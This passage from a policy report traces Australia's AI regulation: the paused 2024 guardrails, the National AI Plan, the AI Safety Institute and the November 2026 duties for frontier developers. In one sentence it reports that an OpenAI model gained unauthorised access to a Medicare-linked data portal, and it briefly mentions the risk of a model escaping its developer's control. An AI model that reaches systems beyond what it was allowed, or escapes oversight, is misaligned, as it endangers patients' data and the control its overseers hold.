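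The estimate doesn't show whether the guardrails were worth having, because it covers the whole gain from AI, not just the part that guardrails might prevent. The cost of complying would also fall unevenly. A large developer could pay for testing and certification much more easily than a regional clinic, and the 2024 proposal would have bound both. The Commission's objection would be stronger if it argued for lighter duties on small deployers, but that would be a reason to amend the guardrails, not necessarily to pause them.

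Waiting for proof of a gap makes most sense when the first failures are small and easy to see. Biased hiring software may do harm for years before anyone collects the evidence, and a very capable model's first failure could be serious. Unless the government says when the pause will end, waiting also prolongs the uncertainty that was already putting businesses off in early 2025.

### Safety in the National AI Plan

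Ayres and Charlton mostly sided with the Commission. They made safety a goal of the plan but left out the mandatory guardrails. Established laws would "remain the foundation", and each regulator would deal with AI in its own field. In fifteen months, the department went from calling the country's regulatory system "not fit for purpose" to calling its legal and regulatory frameworks "robust". The voluntary guidance also became simpler. The 2024 standard had ten guardrails, but by the time of the plan the National AI Centre was promoting six practices for organisations using AI.

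The National AI Plan repeats Husic's argument that Australia can't take advantage of AI's economic opportunities if people don't trust the technology. But the government now meant to earn that trust with existing laws, guidance for businesses and a new body, the AI Safety Institute.

In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton said the institute would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. It would look at "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses the system. It would pass its findings to ministers and regulators, publish safety research and work with similar institutes abroad.

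With $29.9 million, the institute could give regulators technical expertise that many of them lack. But the plan's description of its mission includes no power to demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company. The institute would rely on developers to cooperate and on other agencies to act on its advice. It was also slow to start. In July 2026, about eight months after the announcement, Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, described the appointment of its general manager as recent.

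Ayres and Charlton promised "targeted laws where needed", and the government was already working on privacy law and considering restrictions on "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. They defended the approach as flexible and practical, and said it used regulators' existing expertise. But their account of how they would reduce harms includes no test for when a new law is needed, so it is hard to say what evidence would have changed their minds.

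By then Husic had taken a firmer position than he had in office. From the backbench in August 2025, he called for a single AI law covering the whole economy, the most ambitious of the three options he had listed as minister. A Senate committee on adopting AI had recommended such a law in November 2024 and said it should explicitly treat general-purpose models as high-risk. The government did not formally respond to the committee until April 2026, four months after it had released a plan without one.

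### Binding duties return in 2026

In his data centre speech of 15 July 2026, Albanese also announced an Office of AI within the prime minister's department. According to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the office would draft national standards covering workplace rights and training as well as data centres. Albanese still did not want to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", which he said could cost Australia investment. Kuang reported in *Australia is changing course on AI* that David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, complained that the office would have no statutory powers, and that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "more bureaucracy".

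Five days later, the government published a list of safety priorities, including privacy reform and a digital duty of care, which would make companies responsible for designing services safely. Fraser called them mostly old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or even years.

The government went further after OpenAI reported in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. In October the joint parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting, so the fear that rules would drive developers away looked exaggerated,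 at least for incident reporting.

On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI developers and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. They would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety and security frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the Medicare incident, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

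| Who | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developer operating in Australia | Probably bound, depending on how the government treated general-purpose models | Bound |
| Smaller company that builds a high-risk system, such as hiring software | Bound | Not bound |
| Hospital, bank or employer that uses a high-risk system | Bound | Not bound |
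| Organisation that only uses low-risk AI | Not bound | Not bound |

The new duties would apply to a handful of companies, most of them foreign, and leave out most of the organisations that the guardrails would have covered. The duties address the danger that a powerful model escapes its developer's control or helps someone do serious damage. They would not give a rejected job applicant a way to challenge how hiring software ranked them.

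The government said that rules would build trust and attract investment, much as Husic had argued in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), it had not set a date for introducing the legislation, which parliament must pass before the duties become binding.
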